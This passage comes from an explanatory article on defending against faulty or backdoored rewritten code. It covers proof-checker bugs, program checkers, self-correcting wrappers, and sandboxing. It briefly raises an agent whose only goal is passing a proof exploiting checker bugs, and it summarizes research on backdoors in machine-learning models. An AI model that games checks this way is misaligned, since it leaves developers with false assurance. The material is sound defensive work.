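The checking program can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a fake proof that appears valid in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Another bug in 2026 let Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accept a proof of a false statement. The same proof passed a week-old version of a separately written checker, which had an unrelated bug, as *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains.

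Such bugs matter more if an agent's only goal is to make a proof pass, because the agent might find one before it finds a real proof. Using two up-to-date checkers reduces this risk. The developer should also search for "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof, and for any assumptions the agent has added. Above all, they have to read the statement that the agent proved, because a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't help them.

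### Checking the answer instead of the program

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than proving that a program always gives the right one. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in the late 1980s under the name program checking. A small checker runs after the main program and accepts or rejects its result. The main program can be complicated, badly written or even malicious, as long as the checker is sound and the main program can't alter it.

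To check a sorting program, for example, a checker has to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Checking the order alone would miss a program that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a sorting program that also returns a list of where each number came from. The checker verifies that each number matches the one at its listed position in the input and that no position appears twice. It does a constant amount of work per number and is short enough that people have proved it correct.

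UC Davis' *Lecture 11* gives a method that works without this extra list. If the input numbers are *a*₁ to *a*_N and the output numbers are *b*₁ to *b*_N, the checker calculates two products at a randomly chosen value *x*:

*P*(*x*) = (*x* − *a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂) … (*x* − *a*_N)

*Q*(*x*) = (*x* − *b*₁)(*x* − *b*₂) … (*x* − *b*_N)

If the lists contain the same numbers, the products are always equal. In the example above, *x* = 10 gives 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 for the input and 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 for the output, which exposes the mistake. If the lists differ, *P* − *Q* is a polynomial of degree at most *N* − 1, so the products can agree for at most *N* − 1 values of *x*. The checker can keep the calculation small by working with remainders after division by a large prime *p*. Its chance of missing a mistake is then at most (*N* − 1)/*p*. For a million numbers and a prime near 2⁶¹, that is less than 1 in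 2 trillion. The checker has to choose *x* after it receives the output, or a malicious program could prepare a wrong answer that passes.

Decompression is easy to check if the publisher has signed a fingerprint of the unpacked file. A small program calculates the fingerprint of the decompressor's output and compares it with the signed one. The simpler checksums in many archive formats aren't enough, because they're designed to detect accidental damage, and an attacker who alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match.

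If the publisher has signed only the packed archive, the developer can instead have a separate, well-tested program verify the whole signature and pass only valid archives to the rewrite. The rewrite may still contain the secret value, but the attacker can't get a forged archive through to it. This is one of the easiest protections to add, because it needs no review of the attacker's design and no proof about the rewrite. The developer still has to get the publisher's key from somewhere other than the original library.

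A checker tests only the rewrite's output, so it will accept a sorted list even if the rewrite copied the user's passwords to a server before returning the list.

### Correcting a faulty program without finding the fault

For some calculations, a wrapper program can get the right answer from a program that is sometimes wrong. The wrapper runs the faulty program on random inputs and combines the answers. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method, and Warmbrand (2003) explains it in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

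*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a wrapper around the program picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*. It then uses the program to add those two results, which cancels out *u*. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If the wrapper repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

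An attacker could defeat this simple version by making the program wrong whenever *x* is 7, since the wrapper always includes *x* in its first question. A better method makes each question random on its own. This is possible for the CRC checksum in a ZIP archive. Let ⊕ be the operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For data *x* and random data *r* of the same length,

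CRC(*x*) = CRC(*x* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ CRC(*r*) ⊕ CRC(0).

The last term is the checksum of a string of zeros, which the developer can calculate in advance. Both *x* ⊕ *r* and *r* look like random data, so neither input reveals which file the user cares about. A backdoor that gives a false checksum for one particular file will almost never activate.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this principle to remove backdoors from machine-learning models without first finding them. An earlier result by Goldwasser and others had shown that some such backdoors are practically impossible to detect. The new method makes no assumptions about the model, but it does make some about the right answers, such as that they roughly follow a straight-line or polynomial relationship.

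Most ordinary code has no such structure. Asking about random archives doesn't help decide whether a particular archive's signature is valid, because nearly all random archives are invalid. The method could therefore protect the example library's checksum but not its signature check, which contains the secret value. The open check also lacks this structure.

### Limiting what the rewrite can reach

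A program has to make a request to the operating system to do anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file or a network connection. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) adapt ROSA's method of comparing these requests for use on new versions of software. Their tool, Lily, fuzzes a new version for ten minutes and reports an unusual set of requests only if that set didn't occur in the previous version. On average, it detected backdoors in 90 per cent of trials on individual changes and 83 per cent of trials on full releases. It raised false alarms for 0.2 per cent of safe changes and 4.3 per cent of safe releases.

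Lily needs an earlier version for comparison, so it would be more useful for updates to a rewrite than for its first release. It would also probably miss the secret value, because a library makes the same requests when it unpacks a forged archive as when it unpacks a genuine one.

A library normally has all the permissions of the program that uses it, which is why the malware in LiteLLM could collect so many kinds of password. One way to confine a library is to compile it to WebAssembly, a low-level format that code in C, Rust and other languages can be compiled to. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and no built-in access to files or the network. It can call only the outside functions that the surrounding program gives it. Mozilla has isolated several of Firefox's libraries this way since 2021.

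Capability systems apply the same idea more generally. A program can use a file only if another program has given it a reference to that file, called a capability. Knowing the file's name isn't enough. The developer can give a library access to one folder without exposing everything else the user can open.

The example library does several jobs, and no single part needs access to everything:

| Part of the rewrite | What the developer grants it | What a fault could still do |
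|---|---|---|
| Downloader | Connections to one server | Return a forged archive |
| Signature check | The archive and the publisher's public key | Approve a forged archive |
| Unpacker | The archive and a limited amount of memory | Return altered files or misleading file names |
| File writer | One empty folder | Write the wrong contents in that folder |

None of these parts needs the user's passwords, so none should receive them. The memory limit would also reduce the harm from a bug like the one in lean-zip's archive reader, because the unpacker would stop without crashing the rest of the computer. The helper file can do little harm if it runs inside the unpacker's confinement, but a developer who runs it during installation loses that protection. Confinement doesn't affect the notice.

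Restricting the downloader to one server doesn't fix the disabled certificate check, because the attacker impersonates that server. The surrounding program can instead make the secure connection itself, with certificate checks on, and pass only the downloaded bytes to the rewrite, so the rewrite's own certificate setting no longer matters.

Restrictions around a program can make a visible flaw harmless. In 2,707 of AWS's test samples, whether an attacker could exploit the code depended on its surroundings, such as a network rule that blocked the attack. The models often flagged the code even when such a rule protected it. Those flags were partly justified, because the flaw becomes dangerous again if somebody copies the code to a place without the rule.

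The main weakness of confinement is that the user needs the program's output. An unpacker with no network, no passwords and no access to other files can still put a malicious program among the files it returns. If the user installs that program, it runs outside the confinement with whatever permissions they give it. Checking the archive's signature with a separate tool doesn't prevent this, because the unpacker could alter the files after the check. To rule out such changes, the user needs either a signed fingerprint to compare with the unpacked files or a proof that the unpacker extracts files correctly.
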